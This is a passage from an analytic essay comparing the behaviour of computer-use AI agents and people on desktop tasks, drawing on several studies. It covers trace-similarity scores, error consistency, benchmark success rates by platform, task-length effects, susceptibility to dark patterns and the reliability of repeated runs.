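Effort similarity compares how many actions two users took under each label and how long they spent on them. For each label, MAP squares the logarithm of the ratio between the users' action counts, does the same for their times, adds one to each result and multiplies the two. It sums these products over all labels to get *D*, and the score is 100·e^(−*D*/100). Each label adds at least one to *D*, so even two identical traces with eight labels would score 92. Levels with more labels tend to score lower for this reason alone, which makes effort similarity a poor measure for comparing levels.

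The table gives average pattern similarity. "Agent" on its own means the one with a mouse.

| Pair compared | Operations | Methods | Goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sighted people with one another | 86.2 | 76.8 | 77.5 |
| Agent with sighted people | 42.8 | 73.5 | 77.5 |
| Blind people with one another | 93.8 | 71.4 | 76.4 |
| Keyboard agent with blind people | 88.7 | 70.7 | 70.6 |
| Sighted people with blind people | 33.2 | 72.5 | 74.7 |
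| Agent with blind people | 38.8 | 67.9 | 78.8 |

In its individual operations, the agent resembles sighted people far less than they resemble one another. It double-clicked about twice as often as they did and never dragged anything. Part of the gap may arise because an agent's click command can go straight to a position without a separate pointer movement, while such movements made up about a third of the sighted people's recorded actions.

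At the next level up, the agent and people differ in working style. Typing into a text area made up 27% of the agent's actions, compared with 10% for sighted people. After typing, the agent nearly always selected something next, while people were about equally likely to select something or to move around the interface. The dataset's creators had already noticed that agents often typed a long web address or command where people used menus and links.

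This style is distinctive enough to identify the agents. Gubbi Mohanbabu and colleagues trained a program to guess which of the 16 people and two agents had produced a trace. Using functions and consequences, it was right for 83% of the agents' traces, 44% of the blind people's and 33% of the sighted people's. This result is the study's best evidence that agents have a style of their own.

Most of the difference disappears at the level of methods. Opening something made up 37% of the methods in the agent's traces and 38% in sighted people's, and editing made up 18% in both. The program's success rate at recognising the agents fell to 20%, which is still above the chance rate of under 6%. The agent checked its work more often than sighted people did, and moved or closed windows less often. The agents also tended to skip side goals such as looking for help.

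It is debatable how much this convergence means, because MAP has only 13 named methods and the task largely determines which of them a user needs. Anyone changing a chart's title will open a file and edit something. All the group averages for methods lie between 67.9 and 76.8, so the measure barely separates the groups. It does pick up some differences, though. In 7 of the 30 tasks, sighted and blind people were less alike in their methods than in their operations. In one task the score fell from 82 to 42 because the sighted people closed and checked things that the blind people did not.

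### Blind and sighted users as a test case

The blind participants never used the mouse. A screen-reader user may press Tab six times, listening to each item, to reach a button that a sighted person can point at. Navigation made up 71% of the blind participants' actions and 40% of the sighted participants'. Each stretch of navigation took blind participants nearly ten actions on average, compared with 1.3 for sighted participants. Yet the two groups mostly used the same methods for the same goals.

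A strange record of clicks and keys is therefore weak evidence that a user is alien. MAP measures behaviour in general rather than errors, but the earlier test for an alien failure profile also works here if we compare the agent's difference from sighted people with blind people's difference from them. The agent's operations matched sighted people's more closely (42.8) than blind people's did (33.2), and its methods matched about as closely as blind people's did.

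That is a generous standard, because blind and sighted people differ in input about as much as people can, and for an obvious physical reason. Compared only with people who used the same mouse and keyboard, the agent is an outlier, but the cause may be just as obvious, since it works from still images and clicks by coordinates. Sighted beginners would make a fairer comparison. They might score well below 86.2 against experienced users, but MAP has no such group.

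MAP also does not mark which actions were mistakes, though its designers list errors, recovery and task success as possible additions. Two users can share a method and a goal even if only one gets the right result. For example, the agent that clicked the frame around the slide number would probably have counted as formatting the text, just like a person who succeeded.

In the original dataset, sighted participants rarely failed, but Gubbi Mohanbabu and colleagues describe one who did. A man with 23 years of computer experience knew that PowerPoint could change a slide's orientation but could not find the setting. He looked under "Layout" and tried searching for it, but it was three levels down, under "Design". All eight blind participants failed a task that involved recording part of the screen, because it needed complicated keyboard shortcuts that they did not know. Sighted participants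 could drag the mouse instead.

These are knowledge errors, made by people with about two decades of practice. They fit the earlier point that even a heavy user is a novice in some parts of a program. They also show why the 16 participants cannot represent beginners. Someone in their first week with a computer might not have known that PowerPoint had such a setting or thought to search for it.

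## Whether agents and people fail on the same tasks

A success rate does not show which tasks a user fails. An agent and a novice could each complete 70 of 100 tasks and have no failures in common. In the Windows study, all eight blind participants failed the screen recording task, but it lowered their success rates no more than any other failed task would have.

Whether agents and novices fail on the same tasks matters to anyone deciding what to delegate. If they do, a supervisor who has trained beginners already knows which of an agent's tasks to check. If they fail on different tasks, her experience won't help her much, but the agent will be a better partner for a novice because each can do much of what the other can't.

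### Agreement beyond chance

In *Beyond accuracy*, Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020) proposed a measure of such overlap called error consistency. They developed it to compare people with image-recognition software, but it works for any two users who attempt the same tasks. It is based on Cohen's kappa, a statistic social scientists use to check whether two raters agree.

The calculation starts from the observed agreement, which is the share of tasks on which both users succeed or both fail. Some of this agreement is inevitable. Two users who each complete 95% of the tasks will agree on at least 90% of them, whatever gives them trouble. If their failures are unrelated and their success rates are *p*₁ and *p*₂, the expected agreement is *p*₁*p*₂ + (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂). Kappa then measures how far the observed agreement exceeds this:

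κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

A kappa of 0 means that the two users agree no more often than they would by chance, and a kappa of 1 means that they succeed and fail on exactly the same tasks. A negative kappa means that each tends to succeed where the other fails.

Suppose a person completes 77 of 100 tasks and an agent completes 67. The table shows two hypothetical ways this could happen.

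| | Similar failures | Unrelated failures |
|---|---|---|
| Both succeed | 60 | 52 |
| Only the person succeeds | 17 | 25 |
| Only the agent succeeds | 7 | 15 |
| Both fail | 16 | 8 |
| Observed agreement | 0.76 | 0.60 |
| Kappa | 0.41 | 0.02 |

The expected agreement in both columns is 0.77 × 0.67 + 0.23 × 0.33, or about 0.59. In the first column, kappa is (0.76 − 0.59) / (1 − 0.59), or about 0.41. The agent fails 16 of the 23 tasks that the person fails, so the person's failures help predict the agent's. In the second column, kappa is about 0.02. The agent fails 8 of those 23 tasks, or 35%, barely above its overall failure rate of 33%.

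With these success rates, kappa cannot exceed about 0.76, the value it would have if the agent failed every task that the person failed and ten others. On 100 tasks, two users whose failures are unrelated will usually have a kappa between −0.2 and 0.2 by chance, so a single value of 0.15 would be weak evidence that their failures are related.

Two users can have a high kappa and still fail for different reasons. Geirhos and colleagues compare this to two sorting programs that produce the same list by different methods. In the Wireshark task from OS-Omni, for example, a novice might fail because she has never heard of the export command, while an agent might fail because it clicks the item below that command.

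### Two people as the yardstick

Whether 0.41 is high depends on how well two people would agree. People also fail on different tasks from one another, since one clerk knows mail merge and another knows pivot tables. If two novices had a kappa of 0.45 on these tasks, an agent at 0.41 would differ from them about as much as they differ from each other, but if they had a kappa of 0.8, the agent would differ from them far more.

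In one of the experiments that Geirhos and colleagues analysed, ten people sorted 1,280 altered images into 16 categories such as "car" and "dog". Each image combined the shape of one object with the texture of another and appeared for a fifth of a second. The average kappa was 0.33 between two people, but only 0.07 between people and ResNet-50, a standard image-recognition network. ResNet-50 had a kappa of 0.71 with a second network, which other researchers had modelled on the primate visual system. The two networks therefore tended to fail on the same images as each other, but their errors overlapped much less with people's.

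Those networks date from 2020 or earlier and only had to name an object in a picture, so their results can't be applied to agents working on spreadsheets. The design can still be used to compare an agent with each person separately, and then the people with one another. Averaging the people first would erase the differences between them that the test depends on.

### Eighty-four tasks in a terminal

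No published study appears to report kappa between people and agents on computer tasks. *Beyond Task Completion* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) comes closest. It covers programs that run as text in a terminal window and respond to the keyboard, such as file managers and database clients. Six people and an agent each attempted the same 84 tasks in 15 such programs. The agent ran on DeepSeek V4 Pro, received the screen as plain text and made three separate attempts at each task.

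The six participants had more than five years of programming experience and were proficient with terminals. But the programs had all appeared in 2026, so most of the participants were probably novices at using them.

People completed 76.4% of the tasks at the first attempt and the agent completed 82.9%. The rates are fairly close, but people and the agent often succeeded on different tasks. Hu and colleagues ranked the tasks by success rate, separately for people and the agent, and found a correlation of 0.35 between the rankings. The 95% confidence interval runs from −0.03 to 0.57, so the data are compatible with no relationship and with a fairly strong one. Five tasks were easy for the agent but hard for people, and six were the reverse.

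The true correlation is probably somewhat higher than 0.35. The agent made only three attempts per task, so its success rate on each had to be 0%, 33%, 67% or 100%, and such coarse figures tend to weaken a correlation. The six people's success rates ranged from 62% to 87%. A larger problem is that Hu and colleagues do not report how closely one person's failures matched another's, which leaves no baseline for judging the correlation. If people's failures also matched only weakly, the agent differed from them no more than they differed from one another.

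For the keys that users pressed, the study used the similarity between people as a baseline. On one measure of similarity, pairs of people scored 29 out of 100, and pairs of a person and the agent scored 34. On another measure, the scores were 63 and 60. By that standard, the agent's route through a program was about as similar to a person's as another person's was. The agent's own repeated attempts were much more alike, scoring 74 to 86.

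People and the agent also agreed better on which tasks were laborious. The agent tended to produce more reasoning text on tasks that took people longer, with a rank correlation of 0.62. The correlation between the number of keys people pressed and the number the agent pressed was 0.77. Part of this is trivial, because typing a long text takes anyone many keystrokes, but the correlation was still 0.48 for keys that do not produce text.

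Hu and colleagues repeated the experiment with a smaller DeepSeek model, with colour information added to the text and with images of the screen. The agent's success rates did not correlate significantly with people's in any of the five set-ups, but they correlated strongly from one set-up to another. This resembles the pattern among the image-recognition networks, though it is weaker evidence that machines tend to fail on the same tasks, because all the models came from one company.

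### One agent on six platforms

Shen and colleagues tested much stronger agents, but their data allow only a coarser comparison, by platform. OS-Omni has 48 tasks for each of six platforms and 12 more that use a desktop computer and an Android phone together. Its designers tried to make the platforms equally hard by comparing how many steps a person would need. On the desktop and phone platforms, people took an average of 68 steps and 201 seconds per task.

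The people had basic software skills, but many were presumably novices at the programs, because 180 of the 300 tasks use programs built for the benchmark, such as a mock bank and a mock shop. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed, and its last column shows the number of tasks that use these programs.

| Platform | People | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5.5 | Gemini 4 Argon | Purpose-built |
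|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Windows | 78.4 | 66.7 | 62.5 | 58.3 | 33 of 48 |
| Linux | 74.6 | 89.6 | 85.4 | 95.8 | 2 of 48 |
| macOS | 79.8 | 50.0 | 54.2 | 39.6 | 27 of 48 |
| iOS | 75.2 | 33.3 | 41.7 | 18.8 | 27 of 48 |
| Android | 72.6 | 77.1 | 81.3 | 66.7 | 43 of 48 |
| Web | 76.9 | 87.5 | 70.8 | 81.3 | 48 of 48 |
| Desktop and phone | 83.3 | 58.3 | 83.3 | 50.0 | 0 of 12 |

Across all 300 tasks, people completed 76.5% and GPT-6 Astra completed 67.0%, almost the same rates as in the invented example. Kappa could therefore be anywhere from about −0.37 to 0.76, depending on which tasks each failed.

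Success rates by platform give some indication that agents and people fail on different tasks. People's rates range from 72.6% to 83.3%, whereas Gemini 4 Argon's fall from 95.8% on Linux to 18.8% on iOS. Apart from the two-device tasks, people did best on macOS and Windows, which are among the three worst platforms for all three agents.

Small samples explain little of this. A success rate near 50% on 48 tasks has a margin of error of about 14 points, but the gap between Gemini's results is much larger, with 46 tasks completed on Linux and 9 on iOS. Sample size matters more for the two-device tasks, because there are only 12 and each one shifts the success rate by 8.3 points. Claude's tie with people on those tasks is based on ten successes.

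How agents issue their actions could also matter. On Windows, Linux and macOS, an agent controls the mouse and keyboard with the same kind of code, so this cannot explain why the three agents score 31 to 56 points lower on macOS than on Linux. On phones, an Android agent sends commands with positions in pixels, while an iOS agent fills in a special format that usually gives positions as fractions of the screen. This difference may account for some of the gap of 40 points or more between Android and iOS. The Windows instructions forbid opening a terminal but the Linux instructions do not, so agents may have had a shortcut on some Linux tasks.

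Uneven training is the most plausible main cause. Anyone can copy a Linux machine or an Android emulator freely, while Windows needs activation and the Apple systems need Apple hardware. This makes it easier to give models a lot of practice on Linux, on Android and in a browser, and every agent in the table does best on those three single platforms. Linux was also the best platform for three of the six weaker models that Shen and colleagues tested. The training explanation is still an inference, because the companies do not publish how much their models have practised on each system.

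Nearly all the Linux tasks use real software, such as LibreOffice, which is also common in earlier benchmarks, so the agents may be familiar with both the programs and the operating system. But unfamiliar programs cannot be the whole explanation, since all the web tasks and most of the Android tasks use purpose-built programs, and the agents did well on both sets of tasks.

The human scores vary little between platforms partly because they are averages. Since 78.4% of 48 is not a whole number, they must combine more than one attempt per task, presumably by different people. If half of those people owned Macs and half owned PCs, each person's scores could vary widely while the average stayed even. But each agent's score comes from one model and one attempt per task. A proper comparison would set Gemini's seven rates beside each person's. Even so, it is hard to imagine a person with basic skills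 completing 46 of 48 tasks on Linux but only 9 of 48 on an iPhone.

### Whether longer tasks are harder for agents

How long a task takes people may also help predict whether an agent will fail it. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, bases its best-known measurements on this idea. It defines an agent's time horizon as the time a human expert needs for a task that the agent has a predicted 50% chance of completing.

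The measure makes sense only if tasks that take people longer are also harder for agents. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?*, from 2025, tests this by fitting a curve with slope β to the results. Each time the human time doubles, the agent's odds of failing multiply by *e*^β. If β is 0.6, an agent that completes half of all ten-minute tasks will complete about 35% of twenty-minute tasks and 23% of forty-minute ones. If β is 0.25, the figures are 44% and 38%. METR regards the link as too weak to use if most models have a slope below 0.25.

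Some kinds of task failed the test. For instance, the length of a video hardly predicted whether a model could answer questions about it. METR could not run the test for computer use because it had only overall scores for OSWorld, not results for individual tasks. It instead assumed a slope of about 0.6, the average from its software tasks, and on that basis estimated that time horizons for computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software and reasoning. Because this estimate depends on the assumption that agents and people find the same computer tasks hard, it cannot be evidence that they do. METR put task-level data for OSWorld and similar benchmarks at the top of its list of experiments to run.

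Epoch AI, a research group, reported in 2025 that the best agents of the time could complete about half of software tasks that took experts an hour, but only a little over 40% of tasks on OSWorld, where the median task took people 112 seconds. The time a task takes people therefore does not predict agents' success in the same way for every kind of work. Even within software, it leaves much of the variation in success unexplained. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 always completed about a third of the tasks that take experts between 90 minutes and three hours, and never completed another third.

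*OSWorld 2.0* (2026), by XLANG Lab and collaborators, provides newer data. Two annotators estimated how long each of its 108 tasks would take a skilled user. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 completed 20% to 24% of the tasks estimated to take less than 45 minutes. No model in the comparison completed more than 10% of the tasks estimated at 137 to 163 minutes, and none completed a task longer than that. If the short tasks average about half an hour, these results imply a slope of roughly 0.4 or more, which would pass METR's test. This estimate is rough because each time band contains few tasks.

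*InteractiveWorld* (2026) reports a similar decline, but measures length by the number of actions in a reference solution. Across eight models and 120 tasks, success fell by about 43 percentage points from the shortest tasks of each type to the longest. The paper notes that this is only an association, because longer tasks may also be harder in other ways.

Tasks that take people more steps don't always take them more time. In OS-Omni, macOS tasks took people the most steps, 89 on average, but the least time, 165 seconds. Android tasks took them only 46 steps but 207 seconds. The three leading agents did much better on Android than on macOS. Two platforms are weak evidence, especially since the agents' training probably differed between them, but it would make sense for the number of steps to affect agents more than people, because each step is another chance to make a mistake.

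In *OSWorld 2.0*, tasks that took people a long time were usually hard for agents too, but tasks that people finished quickly were rarely easy for agents. The paper calls a task easy for people if it takes under 30 minutes and hard if it takes over two hours. It calls a task easy for agents if five models earned more than 70% of the available credit on average, and hard if they earned less than 30%. Of the tasks that were hard for people, 76.3% were also hard for agents. Of the tasks that were easy for people, only 11.1% were easy for agents, and 44.4% were hard. In one task, a pop-up moved around the screen. A person would simply close it, but an agent clicked where it had been in the last screenshot.

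These percentages need careful reading because the thresholds are arbitrary and the group of easy tasks may be small. The shares for that group are consistent with only nine tasks, of which one was easy for agents and four were hard. The scales also differ, since difficulty is measured by time for people and by credit earned for agents. A novice may fail a task that a skilled user finishes in 25 minutes.

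Even so, the figures count against the strongest version of the claim that AI errors are scattered. If agents failed about as often on tasks that people find easy as on hard ones, as Schneier and Sanders's account implies, the shares of 44.4% and 76.3% would be about equal. The figures better fit a weaker version, in which agents are likely to fail tasks that take people a long time but can't be relied on to complete short ones.

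### Interfaces that mislead

Dark patterns are interface designs that deliberately steer users into choices they did not intend, such as an unwanted purchase. They allow an unusually direct comparison between people and agents, because researchers can show both the same page and count how often it misleads each group.

In *DECEPTICON*, Cuvin, Zhu and Yang (2025) compared people with six agents on web tasks that contained a misleading element, using 600 generated tasks and 100 from real websites. The generated pages misled people in 31% of cases and the agents in 60% to 79%. The real pages misled people in 33% of cases and the agents in 55% to 71%. When the misleading element was removed from the generated pages, people completed every task and the agents completed nearly 99% or more, so the tasks themselves were not the difficulty.

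People and agents also differed in what misled them. Of the six categories, misleading signs of popularity misled people least often, at 18%, but they misled the agents in 60% to 94% of cases. Extras slipped in without clear consent misled people most often, at 55%, but ranked third for the agents on average. The correlation between the two rankings across the six categories is only about 0.14.

By contrast, *SusBench* (Guo, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) found that people and agents tended to fall for the same types of dark patterns. In the study, 29 people and five agents did shopping and similar tasks on 55 real consumer websites, which the researchers had altered to include nine types of dark patterns. Most of the people did not notice the changes. Both people and agents avoided three of the types less than half the time: options selected in advance, confusing wording and hidden information.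 Both avoided four other types, including fake signs of popularity, more than 85% of the time.

Neither study set out to compare agents with beginners. Groups of people also differ in how susceptible they are to dark patterns. Guo and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which less educated people were more susceptible to some of them and false urgency had more effect on older shoppers. An agent that falls for twice as many dark patterns as the average person might still be within the range of human groups.

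The two studies agree fairly well about people but much less well about agents. Signs of popularity misled people in 18% of cases in one study and in less than 15% in the other. For agents, the rate was at least 60% in the first of these and less than 15% in the second. The studies used different agents and different pages, and it is unclear which difference matters more. The rates by category from Cuvin and colleagues come from websites that a language model generated, while Guo and colleagues altered real ones.

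## Failing at a task the agent has already done

Agents often don't fail the same tasks every time, which makes it harder to compare the tasks they fail with the tasks people fail. The same agent may complete a task in one run and fail it in the next, on an identical machine with identical instructions. A benchmark that runs each task once cannot show this.

Researchers measure consistency by repeating each task. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds, and Pass^k is the chance that all of k attempts succeed. If an agent attempts a task n times and succeeds c times, the standard estimates are:

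Pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k runs out of n. Suppose an agent completes a task in 7 of 10 runs. There are 120 ways to pick three of the 10 runs. All three runs succeeded in 35 of these, so Pass^3 is 0.29. All three failed in only one, so Pass@3 is 0.99. A benchmark averages these figures over its tasks.

Pass@k is relevant when someone checks the results and can keep the best one, and Pass^k when nobody checks. Neither is a forecast, and *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) warns that Pass@k describes an agent as it is now and does not predict or limit what it could do after further training.

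### Ten runs of each task

*On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues, 2026) is the fullest study of consistency in computer use. The researchers had Agent S3, a program that lets a language model operate a desktop, attempt OSWorld tasks ten times each with OpenAI's GPT-5. It completed about 78% of the tasks at least once but only about 36% every time, so it completed about 42% in some runs and not in others.

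The 42% confirms one prediction drawn from Schneier and Sanders, that the same agent would both pass and fail the same task. It does not show that errors are random. If they were, every task would have the same chance of success. Claude Sonnet 4.6 succeeded in 70.2% of single runs, so it would then succeed three times in a row on 0.702³, or 34.6%, of tasks. It actually did so on 61.2%. The table gives the same calculation for the other two leading models in the study.

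| Model | Success in single runs | Three in a row, if every task had that chance | Three in a row, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.2% | 34.6% | 61.2% |
| GPT-5 (with Agent S3) | 57.6% | 19.1% | 45.4% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 50.8% | 13.1% | 35.7% |

Failures therefore cluster on particular tasks. If Claude had always failed the same tasks, the last figure in its row would be 70.2%. The actual figure is about three quarters of the way from the value expected under random failure to 70.2%. Based on the same figures, at most 27% of tasks had mixed results over three runs, compared with the 63% expected if failures were random.

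Any user's failures will cluster to some extent, because some tasks are harder than others. The clustering also comes partly from the tests, since an agent will fail every time on the faulty or impossible tasks that Dong and colleagues found in OSWorld. *PreAct* (2026), a paper on agents that repeat tasks, describes four tasks that failed in all five runs with both Claude and Gemini. It attributes these failures to the interface, not the models' reasoning. In one case, a slider did not respond to the scroll command, and in another, a drawing area was missing from the screen description the agent received.

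### Consistent and inconsistent agents

Newer agents can be far more consistent. Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues (2026) ran OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra five times on 50 OSWorld tasks in *cua-speedrun*. It completed 42 tasks every time, two tasks four times, and six tasks never. Those six tasks accounted for 30 of its 32 failed runs. If GPT-5's single-run success rate over ten runs was close to the 57.6% in the table, at most about half of its failures were on tasks it never completed.

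The two results are not fully comparable, because five runs give an agent fewer chances to be inconsistent than ten. Aggarwal and colleagues also chose their tasks after checking which ones depended on the internet, where pages change from day to day. When they sped up the connection between the agent and the machine, five tasks had mixed results instead of two. Still, this agent's failures on OSWorld would be hard to describe as random.

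GPT-6 Astra's methods varied more than its results. When asked to clean up a column of film titles in a spreadsheet, it succeeded all five times but took between two and seven batches of actions. In the longest run it entered separate formulas for successive rows, and in the shortest it selected the whole column and filled it with a single formula. An office worker who knew how to fill the whole column at once would probably not go back to entering formulas row by row.

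Agents differ more on harder tasks. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) reports 20 runs on each of 507 business-workflow tasks. It uses Pass^20 to estimate the share of tasks an agent completes in all 20 runs, though the estimate gives a little credit for near-perfect records, so the actual share is somewhat lower. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 58.3% of single runs and had a Pass^20 of 46.9%, so most of its successes came from tasks that it completed nearly every time. Kimi K3 completed 93.9% of the tasks at least once, but its Pass^20 was only 17.6%. A manager could learn which tasks to keep away from GPT-6 Astra, but would find few tasks that Kimi K3 always fails or reliably completes.

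An agent's success rate can stay the same between runs even when many task results change. In *ComponentBench* (2026), which tests agents on individual interface components, GPT-5 mini passed 52.5% of 278 tasks in each of two runs, but 17.3% of the tasks changed from pass to fail or the reverse. If it had failed at random at the same rate, about 50% would have changed. The agent's error consistency with itself, measured by the kappa of the previous section, is about 0.65. A kappa of 0.41 between such an agent and a person would therefore indicate more similarity than it seems to, because even two runs of the same agent score well below 1.

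### Removing randomness from the model

The inconsistency can persist even when there is little randomness in the model's choice of words and actions. A setting called temperature controls this randomness, and at zero the model always takes the most probable option. Even then the output can vary, because a server's workload slightly affects the rounding in its calculations. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran 15 models five times per task on customer-service and general-assistant tasks, with the temperature set to zero for every model that supported it. Consistency was still low. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models can do a task in more ways.

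Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues also removed the rounding effect on three small models that they could run themselves. Pass^3, the share of tasks completed three times in a row, rose from 12.5% to 18.0% for OpenCUA and from 15.2% to 20.5% for UI-TARS-1.5, but fell from 22.2% to 16.6% for Qwen3-VL. These rates were still below the models' success rates in single runs, which were 26% to 29%. Since the models now gave the same output for the same input, the remaining variation must have come mostly from the computer. A window that opens a moment late produces a different screenshot, which can lead to a different click and then a different screen.

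Next, each model wrote a plan from the instruction and the opening screenshot, and received that same plan in every run. With randomness also removed, Pass^3 was 21.9% for Qwen3-VL, 18.8% for OpenCUA and 16.9% for UI-TARS-1.5. Qwen3-VL had returned to its original score, and UI-TARS-1.5 did worse than without the plan. Changing plans from run to run was therefore probably not the main problem for these models, although a bad fixed plan can hurt every run.

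### Changing the task and the help

The remaining experiments used the three leading models. The table gives Pass^3, the share of tasks completed in all three runs.

| Condition | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Kimi K2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original tasks | 45.4% | 61.2% | 35.7% |
| Cosmetic changes to the screen | 41.6% | 55.7% | 35.5% |
| Clearer instructions | 57.6% | 67.3% | 38.2% |
| Retries, told only that the attempt failed | 55.7% | 66.8% | 49.6% |
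| Retries, told what was wrong | 63.2% | 70.6% | 63.4% |
| Clearer instructions and a plan from earlier runs | 61.8% | 63.2% | 43.5% |
| The same, with the plan revised once | 65.1% | 66.2% | 42.4% |

The cosmetic changes affected the wallpaper, pointer size, dock position, icon style and time zone. The number of tasks Claude completed every time fell by a net 20. GPT-5's net loss of 10 could be chance, and Kimi barely changed. Part of Claude's inconsistency can therefore come from screen details unrelated to the task. Someone in their first week with a computer might also be confused by a dock on the other side of the screen, but probably not by new wallpaper.

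The researchers had GPT-5 clarify the instructions by adding whatever the marking script required. They then corrected 25 of the 361 tasks by hand, mostly because the rewriting had made them impossible. All three models improved, which suggests that they had been interpreting the same vague instruction in different ways. The evidence is strongest for Claude, whose Pass^3 rose by 6.1 points while its single-run success rose by only 2.9. GPT-5's Pass^3 rose by 12.2 points and its single-run success by 10.5, so most of its gain came from completing more tasks and little from greater consistency.

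Some of the gain came from rewriting instructions to match faulty scripts. One task asked for the addresses of five self-service machines in a district of Shenzhen, but because of a programming error the script accepted only three. Agents that listed five, as the user wanted, failed every time. When the rewritten instruction asked for three, they succeeded every time.

In the retry experiments, an agent that failed could try again up to five times, so success was easier to achieve than in the rows above. It is fairer to compare the two kinds of retry with each other. Explaining what was wrong helped agents considerably more than only telling them they had failed. The difference was largest for Kimi, whose success rate was 63.4% with an explanation and 49.6% without one.

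A language model played the user and wrote the explanations. In one task, the user asked for Times New Roman as the default font. GPT-5 changed the default for the open document, but the script required a change for all future documents. In another, Kimi had to add a note to a slide and inserted a comment, but the script required speaker notes. Both misunderstandings are reasonable, and a new assistant might well share them.

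The simulated user was sometimes more helpful than a real one could be. In one task, Claude had to turn off a setting called "Dim screen when inactive" and did so, but the script checked a different setting. The simulated user then gave the technical name of the setting the script was checking and its required value.

In the last two experiments, a language model compared an agent's successful and failed runs and wrote advice and a plan for later runs. This helped GPT-5 and, to a lesser extent, Kimi. Claude at first became less consistent. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues suspect that the comparison left out much of what Claude did, because Claude tends to work through code and the comparison relied on visible changes to the screen. They conclude that variation in strategy is a key cause of inconsistency. The result for GPT-5 supports this, but the advice also contained new information about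 the task, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of sticking to one strategy.

### Departures from the usual path

A plan fixed at the start may help little because runs go wrong later on. Lee (2026), in *Capable but Unreliable*, analysed 22 models that each attempted 108 tasks three times. These agents called software functions directly instead of working through the screen. Of the model-task pairs, 12.5% succeeded in all three runs, 65.0% failed in all three, and 22.5% had mixed results.

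In the mixed cases, we can compare a model's successful and failed runs on the same task. Lee defined the usual path for a task as the set of tools that appeared in more than half of the successful runs, excluding runs by models from the same family as the one under study. The overlap between a run and this path is the number of tools they share divided by the number that appear in either. On average, successful runs had an overlap 0.06 higher than failed ones.

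Lee found no significant difference between successful and failed runs in the first half of the run. The difference appeared only about three quarters of the way through. An unusual tool call also made the next call 22.7 percentage points more likely to be unusual. Lee concludes that agents drift off course gradually and that the drift causes the failure.

The gradual pattern is well supported, but the causal claim is less secure. An agent already in trouble may turn to unusual tools, in which case the trouble causes the departure from the usual path. Lee acknowledges that some unobserved feature of a run could affect both the path and the outcome, and proposes an experiment that would steer drifting agents back. The effect is also modest. In about 40% of the mixed cases, the successful runs were no closer to the usual path than the failed ones.

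### Systematic and random error

A model that gives the same wrong answer nine times out of nine has made a systematic error. If it gives a different answer each time, much of its error is random. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, separate the two with a standard formula from statistics:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the model's typical answer and the correct one, and variance is the scatter around the typical answer. The measure of incoherence is variance divided by total error, so it is 0 if all the error is systematic and 1 if all of it is random.

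The tests covered multiple-choice questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety, usually with at least 30 answers per question. The longer a model reasoned or the more actions it took, the larger the random share of its error. This was true even when comparing longer and shorter attempts at the same question. Larger models in one family were more coherent than smaller ones on easy questions but not on the hardest.

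Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026), in *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, dispute the finding about size. They show that a model that answers correctly eight times out of nine gets the maximum incoherence score of 1, while one that gives the same wrong answer eight times out of nine gets 0.125. The score therefore tends to rise as a model improves, even if its answers vary less. On four other measures, such as how often two answers to the same question disagree, the largest model in each of three families was more consistent than the smallest.

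The finding about length probably holds despite this objection. Models were less accurate on the questions they reasoned about longest, so the flaw should have lowered the score on those questions, but the score rose. If the finding also holds for computer use, agents should become less predictable as tasks get longer.

Graham and colleagues also argue that a model's answers can vary because the question is ambiguous or because the model has no preference between the options. They wrote 175 questions meant to exclude both causes and asked each of 16 leading models every question 20 times. On average, a model took the equivalent of 1.06 incompatible positions per question. This fits the finding that computer-use agents improved when given clearer instructions. But the models in this study answered single questions and did not operate a computer, so their consistency may not carry over to a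 task that takes fifty clicks.

### The missing human figures

No published study appears to have had the same person, novice or expert, do the same computer task many times and reported how often the outcome changed, so this comparison lacks human data. The nearest studies measured learning. Clarke, Belden and Kim (2016), in *How Does Learnability of Primary Care Resident Physicians Increase After Seven Months*, tested novice and expert doctors on a health-record system in two rounds a few months apart to see how much they had learned, as Kjeldskov and colleagues did with nurses. Two rounds separated by months of practice cannot show whether someone who succeeds at a task one day would fail at it the next.

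Laboratory psychology offers closer evidence, from simpler tasks. In *Opposite effects of interruption frequency on performance*, people repeated a task with a fixed series of steps. They rarely got the steps out of order when left alone but did so more often after an interruption. The results are group averages, so they don't show whether any one person kept making errors at the same step. But they suggest that some human inconsistency has an outside cause, like the tiredness and distraction that Schneier and Sanders mention. An agent in a test doesn't get tired, and usually nobody interrupts it.

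An agent's repeated runs are hard to compare directly with a novice's, because people remember their earlier attempts and a freshly started agent does not. The agent's ten runs are more like ten novices with the same training each doing the task once than like one novice doing it ten times, and it would not be surprising if four of those ten novices failed.

Researchers could make the comparison fairer by giving the agent notes from its earlier runs, as Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues did, and comparing it with people who practise. Or they could extend the test of people on a second text box to a longer series of tasks that require the same knowledge but look different, such as totalling a column in ten unrelated workbooks.

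## What agents and people do after a mistake

An agent that completes a task in one run and fails it in the next may have made the same misclick both times but corrected it only once. Behavior after an error also helps distinguish novices from experts, since Prümper and colleagues observed that novices spent longer handling their mistakes. A user first has to notice the mistake, and can then try another way or get help. If neither works, the user should tell whoever set the task.

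### Noticing the mistake

A person who opens the wrong menu sees it appear right under the pointer, but an agent has to compare two screenshots to work out what, if anything, its click changed. *Desktop-Delta Bench* tests this ability with recordings of people doing office work on Linux. In one type of question, a model sees the screen just before and just after a single action and has to identify the action. In the other, it has to put three shuffled screenshots in chronological order.

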